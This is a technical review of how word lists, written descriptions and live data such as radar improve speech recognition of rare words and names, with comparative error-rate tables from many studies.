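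| Trie-based deep biasing | Recogniser and the layer that reads the tree | Constant lookup time; weaker on lists longer than those in training | Nothing, unless combined with a bonus |
| Tree-constrained pointer generator | Recogniser and pointer component together | Same speed with 1,000 and 5,000 distractors | Nothing; the network sets the mixture |
| Dynamic vocabulary | Recogniser and phrase encoder together | One more output score per phrase at each step | Weight μ on the listed phrases |
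| Word spotting | None if the recogniser has a CTC layer | 15 seconds with 100 entries, 26 with 1,000, for seven hours of audio | Bonus, thresholds, alternative spellings |
| List in a prompt | None, though fine-tuning helps | Steeply rising cost; can break down at a few hundred entries | Wording of the prompt |
| LOGIC | None | 2.8% slower with 2,210 entries | Size of the bonus λ |
| Retrieval of a short list | A retriever; the recogniser can stay frozen | 20 milliseconds for 200,000 entries on a graphics card; more sound-alikes | Number of entries passed on |

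## How many errors do word lists remove?

With a good list, current methods remove about a third to nine tenths of the errors on the listed words. They remove a much smaller share of all errors, because listed words are usually a small part of what people say. Both shares depend on how the researchers made the list.

### The standard test

Many published results come from a test that Le and colleagues released in 2021. It uses the LibriSpeech audiobooks and counts a word as rare if it isn't among the 5,000 most common in the training recordings. Those 5,000 account for 90% of the words spoken there. Each test recording has its own word list, containing every rare word in the correct transcript plus 100 to 2,000 distractors drawn at random from about 209,000 rare words.

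Le and colleagues' best system combined shallow fusion with deep biasing of both the recogniser and its language model. It had these error rates:

| List | Clean recordings, B-WER | Clean, U-WER | Harder recordings, B-WER | Harder, U-WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 1.7% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| 100 distractors | 5.7% | 1.5% | 14.1% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 6.2% | 1.6% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 6.7% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 5.1% |
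| 2,000 | 7.3% | 1.6% | 18.9% | 5.2% |

With 100 distractors, the list removed about half of the errors on listed words. With 2,000, it removed 37% on the clean recordings and 28% on the harder ones. Recognition of the other words didn't get worse.

Newer systems do far better on this test. *RLBR* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the speech LLM Phi-4-Multimodal on prompts with word lists, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that counted an error on a listed word six times as heavily as any other error. With 1,000 distractors, the B-WER was 1.4% on the clean recordings and 4.0% on the harder ones, compared with 7.8% and 17.4% without a list. The training was essential, because the original model, given the same 1,000 distractors, had a B-WER of 86.4% on the clean recordings and an overall WER of about 200%, which is possible only if a model inserts many extra words.

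B-WER and U-WER combine into the overall rate as follows:

WER = s · B-WER + (1 − s) · U-WER

Here, s is the share of words in the correct transcript that are on the list. In the clean LibriSpeech recordings, s is about 11%, so halving the B-WER lowered the overall WER from 2.8% to 2.0%.

Real lists often cover much less. Le and colleagues also tested shallow fusion and deep biasing on Facebook videos, with lists taken from the videos' titles and descriptions. These lists covered 1.5% of the words. B-WER fell from 27.2% to 16.8%, but overall WER fell only from 16.1% to 16.0%. For the voice assistant, where contact names made up 13.4% of the words, B-WER fell from 48.3% to 11.8% and overall WER from 14.4% to 9.3%.

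A small change in WER can still matter to the reader. *Tree-constrained Pointer Generator with Graph Neural Network Encodings for Contextual Speech Recognition* (2022) used word lists taken from meeting slides. These lists also covered only 1.5% of the spoken words, but readers needed most of those words to understand the sentence.

### Lists made from the correct transcript

Unlike many real lists, the LibriSpeech lists are never missing a word that the speaker needs. Their distractors are also easier to reject, because words drawn at random from audiobooks seldom sound like the word in the recording. A hospital's drug list, by contrast, contains both hydralazine and hydroxyzine. *Contextual Earnings-22* (Durmus, Cen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism and offers a test that uses names from company earnings calls.

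Bataev, Grigoryan and colleagues (2026), in *TurboBias 2.0*, used that test to compare lists of different quality. Each clip lasts 15 seconds and contains at least one name of a person, company or product. Their method adds bonuses during a beam search, and recall of the names depended heavily on the list:

| List | Recall of names | Overall WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 14.0% |
| Names from all the calls | 74.8% | 12.8% |
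| Names from the same call | 83.0% | 12.6% |
| Only the names in the clip | 87.0% | 12.2% |

Bataev and colleagues regard the list for the same call as the realistic case, because the shortest list requires knowing what the speaker will say. The list for the call kept most of the benefit, but it is still somewhat idealised. Durmus and colleagues had extracted its names from a transcript of the whole call, so no spoken name was missing. A company that made its list from the invitation and the slides would probably miss a few.

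### Biasing methods compared with speech LLMs

Huber and Waibel ran the broadest of these comparisons. They added two biasing methods to Whisper and compared them with three speech LLMs that accept a word list in the prompt: Qwen3-ASR, Qwen3-Omni and VibeVoice-ASR.

One method for Whisper compares each step of the transcript with all the entries and uses only the most relevant one, or none. This avoids blending thousands of vectors, which made CLAS fail on long lists. The other method uses a dynamic vocabulary. Huber and Waibel trained only the added parts, using Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud.

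The test recordings were LibriSpeech audiobooks, company earnings calls and YouTube clips, and each contained at least one rare word. Each list held the rare words in its recording, and some lists also held up to 250 distractors from other recordings in the same test. The table gives the B-WER in per cent with no list, with an exact list, and with an exact list plus 250 distractors.

| System | Earnings calls | YouTube | LibriSpeech, clean | LibriSpeech, harder |
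|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, one entry at a time | 18.7 → 11.7 → 11.9 | 48.1 → 16.9 → 17.2 | 23.3 → 7.1 → 7.2 | 36.9 → 12.6 → 12.6 |
| Whisper, dynamic vocabulary | 18.7 → 9.8 → 11.2 | 48.1 → 5.7 → 6.7 | 23.3 → 4.6 → 4.7 | 36.9 → 10.4 → 10.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 21.6 → 11.3 → 15.7 | 56.8 → 24.5 → 48.3 | 17.2 → 6.2 → 11.0 | 31.5 → 10.3 → 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 30.8 → 13.1 → 18.4 | 51.6 → 5.1 → 27.0 | 11.7 → 1.1 → 3.8 | 23.0 → 3.6 → 8.4 |
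| VibeVoice-ASR | 24.6 → 9.4 → 16.4 | 60.2 → 4.2 → 27.9 | 22.5 → 3.0 → 9.9 | 41.5 → 7.9 → 24.6 |

With an exact list, a speech LLM had the lowest B-WER on every test. VibeVoice-ASR was best on earnings calls and YouTube, and Qwen3-Omni was best on the audiobooks. *The Trade-off Was in the Labels* (2026) reports a similar benefit on another set of earnings calls. Putting the relevant words before the audio raised a speech LLM's recall of names from 66.7% to 95.6%, and the benefit remained after up to 12 seconds of unrelated speech.

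On YouTube, 250 distractors removed nearly half of Qwen3-Omni's improvement and about three quarters of Qwen3-ASR's, but almost none of the dynamic vocabulary's. Just 10 were enough to put the dynamic vocabulary ahead of all three speech LLMs on YouTube and earnings calls. On the audiobooks, Qwen3-Omni stayed ahead even with 250.

The method that uses one entry at a time was the steadiest, but on YouTube it did much worse than the dynamic vocabulary. Huber and Waibel suspect this is because the YouTube clips are longer than the Common Voice recordings they used for training.

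Another test used lists of 250 distractors without any of the words the speaker said. On earnings calls, these lists raised the B-WER of the dynamic vocabulary from 18.7% to 29.0%, and that of the other Whisper method to 22.0%. Most of the extra errors with the dynamic vocabulary were insertions of listed words. The speech LLMs were about as accurate as they had been without a list. The dynamic vocabulary is therefore the better choice for a long list that contains the right words, but it is riskier if the list might belong to the wrong meeting.

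A model with a low B-WER can still make more errors overall than another model. On YouTube, Qwen3-Omni had an overall WER of 7.1% with an exact list, and VibeVoice-ASR had 7.7%. Whisper had 5.8% without any list, because it made fewer errors on the other 98% of the words. The dynamic vocabulary lowered Whisper's WER to 4.9%, removing about a sixth of all errors. On earnings calls it lowered the overall WER from 13.5% to 12.3%, removing about a tenth of the errors. The share would be smaller in ordinary use, since Huber and Waibel included only recordings that contained a rare word.

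The order of the list also affects speech LLMs. Huber and Waibel found that all three were better at recognising a word near the beginning of the prompt. They sorted every list alphabetically, because putting the spoken words before the distractors would have inflated the results. The two Whisper methods give the same result in any order. Someone using a speech LLM could put the most important names first. Test results that don't state the order may be inflated.

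### Removing distractors before transcription

To reduce the errors that long lists cause, Huber and Waibel had Qwen3-Omni check each entry against the recording and passed on only the entries it accepted. The last three columns of this table give B-WER with 250 distractors.

| Test | Precision of filter | Recall of filter | Entries kept per recording | Qwen3-Omni, unfiltered | Qwen3-Omni, filtered | Dynamic vocabulary, unfiltered |
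|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls | 34.1% | 93.8% | 3.7 | 18.4% | 14.7% | 11.2% |
| YouTube | 93.7% | 94.1% | 1.0 | 27.0% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 85.1% | 98.8% | 1.5 | 3.8% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 59.7% | 97.0% | 2.2 | 8.4% | 5.8% | 10.7% |

The low precision on earnings calls did little harm, because a list of about four entries is still short. Recall matters more, because the list can't help the recogniser with a word that the filter has removed. On YouTube, the filter wrongly rejected about 6% of the spoken words. When the list was already exact, filtering it raised Qwen3-Omni's B-WER from 5.1% to 8.6%.

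On most tests, filtering brought the other two speech LLMs close to their results with exact lists. But on YouTube and earnings calls, all three still had a higher B-WER than the dynamic vocabulary, which needed no filter.

The filter also takes a lot of compute. Checking about 250 entries against each of 6,363 YouTube clips requires querying a model with 30 billion parameters roughly 1.6 million times.

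Filters that need less compute can work well. *VISH-ASR* (Gu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) searches the frame probabilities of a CTC layer for each listed word, much as the word spotter does, and passes the ten best matches to a speech LLM. Searching for 2,000 words takes 0.4 seconds per recording, not counting the audio encoder. On LibriSpeech, the method lowered the B-WER from 9.3% to 3.7% on the clean recordings and from 20.0% to 8.0% on the harder ones. An exact list would have given 2.8% and 5.8%, so the filter kept about 85% of the possible improvement.

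In *COALA*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a speech LLM to score the entries. A small model can depend heavily on this filtering. On the clean recordings, an unfiltered list with 500 distractors lowered its B-WER only from 23.4% to 20.4%, while the filtered list lowered it to 3.3%.

### When the spelling doesn't match the sound

A recogniser can miss a word that is on the list, even when the list contains no distractors. Every method has to match the written entry to a sound, and it learns how spelling relates to sound from ordinary words, whose patterns names often don't follow. Given audio of the celebrity name "Blac Chyna", a recogniser will write "black china", and a bonus for the correct spelling won't help if the search never includes those letters among its candidates.

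One remedy is to predict how the recogniser will misspell a new name. In *Improving Contextual Recognition of Rare Words with an Alternate Spelling Prediction Model*, Drexler Fox and Delworth (2022) trained a small model to do this, using 673,366 pairs of correct and wrong text collected from a recogniser's errors. The search then gives the bonus to the predicted misspellings as well, and writes the correct name wherever it selects one of them.

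They tested this on the Earnings-21 calls with a list of 1,013 names and phrases. These are the results with the same bonus for both lists:

| List | Recall of rare words | Recall of words never seen in training | Overall WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 0% | 13.10% |
| Correct spellings only | 41.2% | 21.9% | 12.99% |
| With alternate spellings | 55.5% | 43.2% | 13.14% |

"Rare" here means the word appeared fewer than 100 times in the recogniser's training data. Recall is 0% without a list because the search method can then output only words from a fixed vocabulary.

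A larger bonus alone would have produced part of the improvement from alternate spellings. When Drexler Fox and Delworth set the bonuses so that the lists with and without alternates both gave an overall WER of 13.2%, the alternates raised recall of rare words from 51.4% to 57.3% and recall of unseen words from 28.9% to 44.5%. Alternates are therefore most useful for words that are new to the recogniser.

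More than half of the unseen words were still missing. The recogniser transcribed the company name "Acelrx" as "excel x", but the model's top predictions for the error were "aerx" and "acells". For the product name "Galleri", the model correctly predicted "gallery", but the software discards predictions that are common words. Without that rule, a list containing "Waze" could cause the software to replace every "was" in the transcript with "Waze".

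Prompts to speech LLMs can instead include hints about pronunciation. In *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues*, the name "Shelley" comes with the words "sheriff, legal", whose first syllables together sound roughly like the name. With 200 entries per list, the best type of hint lowered the average B-WER on three collections from 10.6% to 8.8%. On the harder LibriSpeech recordings, similar hints lowered it from 5.8% to 4.4%, while exact phonetic spellings lowered it to 3.4%. Familiar words that sound similar are easier for users to supply, since most can't write phonetic spellings.

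Users can also correct the transcript as they go. *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Huber and Waibel, 2025) gives the example of Lottia, a genus of sea snails. The paper's recogniser, which uses a dynamic vocabulary, wrote "Lodea" in one recording and "Latia" in another, although "Lottia" was on the word list both times. If a user corrects "Lodea", an ordinary search-and-replace will fix later cases of "Lodea" but not "Latia".

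The method makes the correction more general. It compares the audio with the vector for "Lodea", the spelling the model associates with this sound, and writes "Lottia" when that entry is the best match. "Latia" sounds enough like "Lodea" that the method can write "Lottia" for it too.

For the test, they kept only rare words that their recogniser had got wrong in at least two YouTube clips despite an exact list. With one correction for each word, taken from a different clip, the B-WER changed as follows:

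| Method | B-WER |
|---|---|
| Word list alone | 82.8% |
| List, then search-and-replace | 46.2% |
| List with the new type of entry | 30.6% |
| Both kinds of correction | 24.5% |

The U-WER stayed at about 6%. Using up to four corrections per word lowered the last figure to 21.6%. The method can't help when the recogniser leaves a word out, because there is no wrong word to correct. It can also cause false matches if the wrong word is common.

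The 82.8% results from selecting hard cases, so it doesn't measure how often lists fail. Huber and Waibel started with 8,510 occurrences of rare words on YouTube, and only 379 remained in the test. On Earnings-21, only five words had failed at least twice. Spelling mismatches are therefore a small part of the problem once the list is in use, but they tend to affect the same names every time.

### Rare words and real changes of domain

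All of these tests use rare words to imitate a change of domain, which works fairly well for vocabulary. The two Whisper methods were trained on recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, yet removed 37% to 88% of the errors on listed words in earnings calls and YouTube clips. Le and colleagues' methods also worked with real contact lists and video descriptions.

The words in these tests may not be new to the models. Huber and Waibel counted a word on YouTube as rare if it occurred at least four times but only in one video. Whisper's training data may include many such words. Speech LLMs have also learned from huge amounts of text. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) checked the English test and development sentences of Common Voice against the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and found nearly a third of them there word for word, in Wikipedia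 articles. A model trained on that text has an advantage on those sentences that it wouldn't have on a new word, such as the name of a drug approved last month.

Word lists help much more when the recogniser is unfamiliar with the words. In *Boundary-Free Contextual Biasing* (2026), a method for adding bonuses raised a Mandarin recogniser's recall of difficult rare names from 8.9% to 66.5%. On another collection, where the recogniser already found 88.6% of the listed names, the same method helped little and added insertions. An operator can therefore improve a list by leaving out names that the recogniser already gets right.

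A new domain also changes much that isn't on any list, such as the microphones, the accents and the way people talk. Bataev and colleagues compared two recognisers for live transcription on three hours of medical speech, giving both lists of medical terms. The recognisers scored similarly on the listed terms, with F-scores (which combine precision and recall) of 71.1% and 68.2%, but their overall WERs were 14.0% and 18.0%, so the choice of recogniser still mattered a great deal. Bataev and colleagues also found that a list couldn't make up for the accuracy another recogniser lost when switched to live transcription.

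The mock consultations that Behling used are an extreme case. They contained so few medical terms that even a word list that corrected every one would have lowered the dictation recogniser's overall error rate of 42.8% by less than one percentage point, and the rest of the conversation would have remained very hard to read.

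## Does a written description of the setting help as much as a word list?

A written description usually helps less than a word list, although it can come close when the list is a poor match for the recording. A word list gives the recogniser the exact spelling of each name. A description such as "a cardiologist is dictating a letter" contains none of the names, so it helps only if the model has learned which words cardiologists use. But a description might help with words that aren't on the list, which the list itself can't do.

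### Seven prompts for the same recordings

Joshi, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *IndicContextEval*, compared descriptions and lists directly. They used 56 hours of speech from 555 people in eight Indian languages. The speakers were students and professionals in 23 fields, such as medicine, law and robotics, who either read sentences aloud or talked freely about their subject. The models transcribed the recordings with seven different prompts:

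1. an instruction to transcribe, with no context
2. the name of the language
3. the language and a block of metadata, giving the style of speech, the speaker's region and a sentence about the field
4. the language and a short prose description, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote from the same metadata
5. the language and 20 to 30 technical terms from the field, in the Latin alphabet
6. the language and the same terms in that language's own script
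7. the language and 20 to 30 terms from an unrelated field, such as medical terms for a talk about robotics

Joshi and colleagues picked the terms at random from the field's vocabulary, so the speaker may not have said them. The table shows the word error rate (WER) in per cent.

| Prompt | GPT-4o Transcribe | Gemini 3 Flash | Sarvam Audio | Gemma-3N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 29.8 | 24.3 | 20.4 | 51.2 |
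| Language | 28.6 | 18.9 | 16.9 | 38.7 |
| Language, metadata | 28.4 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 52.2 |
| Language, prose description | 26.1 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 40.2 |
| Language, terms in Latin script | 28.0 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 46.4 |
| Language, terms in native script | 26.0 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 43.1 |
| Language, terms from the wrong field | 28.5 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 48.0 |

The name of the language was the most useful fact for three of the four models. Without it, a model has to infer the language from the sound and sometimes writes the transcript in the wrong script.

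For GPT-4o Transcribe, the prose description helped about as much as the best word list. Compared with naming the language alone, the description lowered the WER by 2.5 points and the native-script list lowered it by 2.6. For Gemini 3 Flash and Sarvam Audio, the list helped nearly three times as much as the description. Gemma-3N got worse with every kind of context except the name of the language.

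The word list helped most with technical terms. In native script, it removed about a third of the errors on these terms for GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Flash, a quarter for Gemma-3N and a sixth for Sarvam Audio. The gains may be smaller in ordinary use, because a language model wrote the sentences for the read-aloud recordings around each field's vocabulary.

The same list in the Latin alphabet was much less useful, and it made Gemini 3 Flash worse. The speakers used many English terms, but the correct transcripts spell them in the local script, so the model still has to work out the spelling from a Latin list. An operator should therefore write each term as it should appear in the transcript.

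The metadata lowered GPT-4o Transcribe's WER by only 0.2 points, less than the prose description based on the same facts. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the form of context matters as much as its content. But Gemini 3 Flash may also have added words typical of the subject when it turned a few facts into prose.

The list from the wrong field made almost no difference to GPT-4o Transcribe or Sarvam Audio, and raised Gemini 3 Flash's WER by 0.8 points. It raised Gemma-3N's by 9.2 points, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to blind reliance on the listed terms. But correct metadata raised Gemma-3N's WER even more, by 13.5 points, and the wrong list left its error rate on technical terms almost unchanged, at 36.3% compared with 35.5%. Gemma-3N therefore seems to handle structured prompts poorly in general. Even with the correct native-script list, 13% of its transcripts contained severe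 repetition or invented text.

A wrong list also affects other models to different degrees. In *Think Before You Transcribe* (2026), lists made up entirely of wrong entries clearly raised the WER of Kimi-Audio, Step-Audio and Valley3 but barely affected CAST, the paper's own method.

### A subject label, a film title and a list of names

A description helps more when it is specific. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ContextASR-Bench*, using about 40,000 synthetic recordings in English and Mandarin. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the texts and filled them with names and technical terms. In some recordings, one person talks about a field such as medicine, and the description is only the name of the field. In the others, several people discuss a film, and the description is its title. For comparison, the models being tested also received a list of the names in the recording,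 with no distractors.

The table gives the percentage of English names that each model missed with no context, with the description and with the list.

| Model | Talks: none → field → list | Film discussions: none → title → list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 52.3 → 51.6 → 35.1 | 44.9 → 40.0 → 32.9 |
| Baichuan-Audio | 26.8 → 25.8 → 4.6 | 23.3 → 17.8 → 3.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | 19.5 → 18.6 → 8.0 | 17.7 → 16.5 → 11.3 |
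| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 30.2 → 29.9 → 6.5 | 30.8 → 26.0 → 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 3B | 28.3 → 28.3 → 9.7 | 29.3 → 27.3 → 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 7B | 21.3 → 21.1 → 8.7 | 20.5 → 18.4 → 9.2 |

Naming the field lowered the share of missed names by at most one percentage point. Giving the film title lowered it by 1 to 5 points, between an eighth and two fifths of the improvement from the exact list.

The word "medicine" fits thousands of drugs and diseases, but a film title identifies one cast and set of characters. A model that has learned about the film from text can supply those names itself, so the title works like a word list. If this is why titles help, they should help much less with films released after the model's training.

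The comparison favours the lists because they were exact. The random lists in IndicContextEval had a much smaller advantage over descriptions. The two Baichuan models' results with lists are also misleading, because the models sometimes output only the names in the prompt instead of a transcript, and the test counts those names as found.

### A prompt that contains the correct transcript

Even a perfect prompt can make almost no difference to a model's accuracy. Piskala tested Whisper-small on synthetic speech about finance, medicine, law and technology. Its WER was 9.98% without a prompt. A description of the speaker, such as "This is British female speaking", lowered it to 9.95%, and adding the field and the speaker's job made no further difference. Using the correct transcript of the recording as the prompt lowered it only to 9.92%.

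A deliberately wrong description, such as one labelling a sentence about finance as being about cooking recipes, also gave 9.95%. On the medical recordings, the correct transcript lowered the WER by 0.18 points, and a note describing the recording as being about car repair lowered it by 0.12. Most of this tiny improvement therefore did not depend on the prompt's content.

The likely reason is that Whisper treats a sentence in its prompt as something the speaker has just said, and speakers seldom say the same sentence twice in a row. OpenAI designed the prompt to hold the transcript of the preceding audio, so that the transcript of a long recording would be consistent. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* reports that when Gao and colleagues (2025) studied children reading aloud, prompts based on the text being read raised the WER, while irrelevant text lowered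 it.

Whisper can learn to use descriptions through fine-tuning. Liao, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Domain-Sensitive Speech Recognition with Prompt-Conditioning Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned it on examples with prompts about the domain. This lowered its word error rate by up to 33% on datasets it hadn't been trained on, including medical conversations and air traffic control.

Piskala concludes that current systems in general make too little use of context, and calls this the "context-utilization gap". The evidence is too narrow to support that conclusion, because the prompt results come from one small model and clean synthetic speech. The larger models that Joshi and Wang tested clearly did use their prompts.

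### A trial on old cassettes

Cochran, Dodson and Nore, who wrote *No Detectable Change*, tested prompts on real recordings in a working product. Dialog Scribe is a web application for transcribing interviews. Nore had used it for oral-history interviews about Skagway, Alaska, which someone had recorded on cassettes in the 1970s and 1980s. The team transcribed 19 cassette sides again, about 10.6 hours of poor-quality audio with eight interviewees, using three prompts:

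- no prompt
- general instructions about format and speakers, without any names
- the full prompt from normal use, with the participants' names, a line of biography and usually 34 local places, people and railway terms

The full prompt combined a description with a word list. The team preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis methods before scoring the full set of results. This stopped them from choosing a favourable measure afterwards.

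With gpt-4o-transcribe, the full prompt changed the word error rate (WER) by a median of +0.6 points compared with no prompt (95% interval −1.1 to +1.0). WER rose on twelve sides and fell on seven. The full prompt was no better than the general instructions, with a median difference of 0.1 points. With gemini-2.5-flash, the median change was −0.4 points, but the interval ran from −2.5 to +7.0. Its output, which in one transcript repeated the same passage 3,924 times, was too unstable to support a conclusion.

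Cochran and colleagues confirmed that the prompts had reached the models. Rare listed words such as "hostler", a railway job, appeared in one interview's transcripts only with the full prompt. The correct transcripts probably also favoured the full prompt slightly, because Nore made them by correcting drafts the software had produced with context.

A week later, the team transcribed four of the sides five more times with each prompt. The difference between the full prompt and no prompt on gpt-4o-transcribe ranged from −10.2 to +25.0 points, with a median of +0.2. With so much variation between runs, transcribing each side once isn't enough to detect a half-point change. The original interval comes from one run, so the average over many runs could be somewhat different.

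### How an improvement disappears from the WER

The full prompt did seem to help with the words it listed. For gpt-4o-transcribe, the error rate on those words fell from 23.7% to 22.0%. But they made up only 5,067 of about 110,400 words in the correct transcripts, or 4.6%. Their effect on the overall WER was therefore

0.046 × 1.7 points ≈ 0.08 points

The model got about 86 more listed words right, but it made roughly 200 more errors on the other words in the same recordings, raising its error rate on them from 34.9% to 35.1%. Those errors more than cancelled the gain on the listed words, though a 0.2-point change is far too small to attribute to the prompt. Even correcting every listed word would have lowered the WER by only 1.1 points, from about 35%.

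These figures leave out words the model inserted. When Cochran and colleagues included those words and pooled all 19 sides, the WER fell by 0.4 points, so even the direction of the overall change depends on how it is calculated.

The evidence for this gain is weaker than for the main result, because the team thought of the analysis only after seeing the data. Nore also wrote the word list and the correct transcripts, so a model that copied his spellings would score well. However, the gain was larger when the team counted only complete phrases, such as "White Pass" but not "Pass" alone. The error rate on these phrases fell from 29.0% to 23.0%, with decreases on 13 of the 19 sides and increases on four. Complete phrases were about 1.2% of the words, so this larger gain again lowers WER by only about 0.07 points.

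Such a change could still matter to some readers. Without a prompt, gpt-4o-transcribe never wrote the place name Dyea, which speakers mentioned 11 times. With the full prompt, it wrote the name five times, so a historian searching the transcripts for it would get some results. But the number of listed terms the model wrote beyond those spoken also rose, from 18 to 48.

The team's preregistered measure for names also did not show the gain. It covered hundreds of proper nouns, most of them not in the prompt, so it diluted the effect much as WER does. The prompt also led the models to label speakers by name. The scoring removed these labels before comparing the texts, and nobody checked whether they were correct.

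The same dilution appeared when Durmus and colleagues gave lists of names to six systems, including commercial services from Deepgram, AssemblyAI and OpenAI. The clips contained two names on average. Every system's F-score on the names improved, but WER improved only modestly for some systems and got worse for OpenAI's Whisper-1.

WER can also hide large differences between models. *KeyASRBench* (Wei and Zhao, 2026) measured how often recognisers got whole key phrases wrong, such as names of products and companies. On Chinese recordings, two systems had overall error rates of 5.31% and 5.35%, but their error rates on key phrases differed by 14.6 points. In one sentence, a recogniser wrote "Cloud Code" for the product "Claude Code", but the sentence's error rate was only 1.69%.

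### Which errors can a prompt correct?

An earlier experiment by Cochran, *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition with Text Prompts* (2024), had a very different result. On recordings of air traffic control, prompts about the domain roughly halved the WER of Whisper Small and Whisper Medium.

Cochran and colleagues suggest that a prompt helps in proportion to the share of errors it can address. Air traffic messages consist largely of call signs, waypoints (named positions on a route) and standard phrases, which a prompt can list. Many of the errors on the cassettes came from bad audio and from models being unstable on long recordings, which a list cannot correct. They present this as a hypothesis because neither study sorted the errors by cause.

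One can make the hypothesis more precise. Let a be the share of all errors that fall on words in the prompt or list, and let r be the fraction of those errors that the context removes. If other words stay the same, then

relative fall in WER = a × r

The hypothesis is about a, but r can vary just as much. The next table estimates both from published error rates. Its first two rows use the results of Le and colleagues, whose method doesn't use a prompt.

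| Test | a: share of errors on words in the context | r: fraction of those removed | Fall in WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant, list of contacts | 45% | 76% | 35% |
| Facebook videos, words from titles and descriptions | 3% | 38% | Under 1% |
| Cassettes, gpt-4o-transcribe, full prompt | 3% | 7% | 0.2% from listed words |
| Whisper-small, correct transcript as prompt | 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

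The first two rows support the hypothesis. Both lists removed a good part of the errors on the words they contained, but only the contact list covered enough errors to change the WER much.

For the cassettes, *a* was low, as Cochran and colleagues suggest, but *r* was low too. Given an exact list, the speech LLMs that Huber and Waibel tested removed about half to nine tenths of the errors on listed words, compared with 7% on the cassettes. The poor audio may be part of the reason. The cassette list also covered a whole interview, so most of its entries were distractors at any given moment.

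Piskala's prompt contained every word the speaker said, so it could in principle have corrected every error, but the model hardly used it. The share of errors that a prompt can address, a, therefore sets only an upper limit on the benefit, and how much of that benefit the user gets depends on how well the model uses the prompt.

The air traffic prompts halved the WER, so at least half of all errors must have been on words or phrases the prompts could correct. If the prompts removed three quarters of those errors, as the contact list did, then about two thirds of all errors must have been correctable. That is plausible for such repetitive speech, and a controller's radar already shows which aircraft might be speaking. Cochran and colleagues also report that the gain was larger where the prompt and the correct transcript shared more words.

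It is still unclear why Whisper Small gained so much from these prompts but nothing from Piskala's. The air traffic prompts may have shown the model what style to write in, since Whisper tends to continue in the style of its prompt. If the correct transcripts spelled out "one two three" where Whisper would write "123", copying the prompts' style would have removed many errors without the model recognising any more of the speech.

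*Efficient domain-adaptation of Whisper on resource constrained devices* (2026) also reports an unusually large gain on air traffic control. Its adaptation method lowered the WER by 61.8 percentage points there, while the WER rose by 0.3 on ordinary German speech. This fits the hypothesis, but the figures are for a complete adaptation pipeline, so they don't show how much written context contributed. Part of the improvement, according to the paper, came from fewer hallucinations (text with no basis in the audio).

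The two parts of ContextASR-Bench allow another test, since the talks contain more than twice as many names per hour as the film discussions. If the hypothesis is right, an exact list should lower the overall WER more on the talks. It did so for all six models in English and for four of the six in Mandarin. In English, the WER of the larger Qwen2.5-Omni fell by 29% on the talks and by 8% on the film discussions. The two kinds of recording also differ in length, number of speakers and type of name, so the density of names may not be the only cause.

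### Newer speech models

Cochran and colleagues suggest that prompts may also help large recent models less, because these already recognise most general vocabulary. But names remain difficult for them. Wei and Zhao tested seven recent systems without any context. The systems' overall error rates were 5% to 13%, but they got 14% to 34% of the key phrases wrong. Wei and Zhao had chosen many of the clips because other recognisers, or some of the same ones, had done poorly on them. On a smaller sample chosen without regard to any model's errors, the systems still got 11% to 27% of the key phrases wrong.

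Word lists correct many of these errors. In Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), a list raised the recall of personal names from 32% to 83%, from 37% to 95% and from 62% to 99% in three recent models. Lists can also improve overall accuracy when speakers constantly mention brands and products, as presenters do in live online selling. *TLive-Omni* (2026) tested lists of up to 1,000 keywords on this kind of speech. The lists substantially raised recall for both versions of its model and lowered the share of characters transcribed incorrectly.

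Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes the newest of these models, five versions of its recogniser for different uses, such as live captions and voice input. All five accept word lists and the transcript of earlier speech from the same session. The operator can also specify the language, but the report doesn't mention a description of the setting among the inputs for transcription.

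The transcript of earlier speech may partly replace a written description. If a speaker has already named a colleague or a file, the transcript gives the model both the topic and the spelling. The report on version 3.0 gives examples in which this context corrected a later word that sounded like something else. The method depends on the first mention being transcribed correctly, because a misspelled name becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

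## What do live facts about place and time add?

Live facts help most when they narrow the possible answers to a short list. In air traffic control, radar shows which aircraft a controller could be talking to. On noisy radio, this information raised the share of correctly transcribed callsigns from 41% to 70%. The location of a photograph helps a model identify animals and plants in a similar way. But these facts can mislead the model, for example when an aircraft is missing from the radar data or an animal has strayed outside its usual range.

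### From radar to a word list

A callsign identifies one flight. It is usually an abbreviation for the airline followed by a number, sometimes with letters. Controllers begin each instruction with the callsign so that the right pilot responds. Aircraft broadcast their identity and position by radio, and organisations such as the OpenSky Network store the messages. Software can therefore look up which aircraft were nearby when someone spoke, although this assumes the broadcasts are genuine.

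Nigmatulina, Braun and colleagues (2021), in *Improving callsign recognition with air-surveillance data in air-traffic communication*, made a new bias list for every utterance:

1. The software expands each code into the words a controller would say. RYR1RK becomes "ryanair one romeo kilo". DLH5KX has two spoken forms, "lufthansa five kilo x-ray" and "hansa five kilo x-ray", and the list includes both.
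2. The recogniser's language model is a graph in which each word has a cost. Before the search, the software lowers the cost of word sequences that match a listed callsign, and adds any sequences that the graph lacks.
3. The search produces a lattice, a compact graph of candidate transcripts. The software lowers the cost of listed callsigns there too, and then chooses the cheapest transcript.

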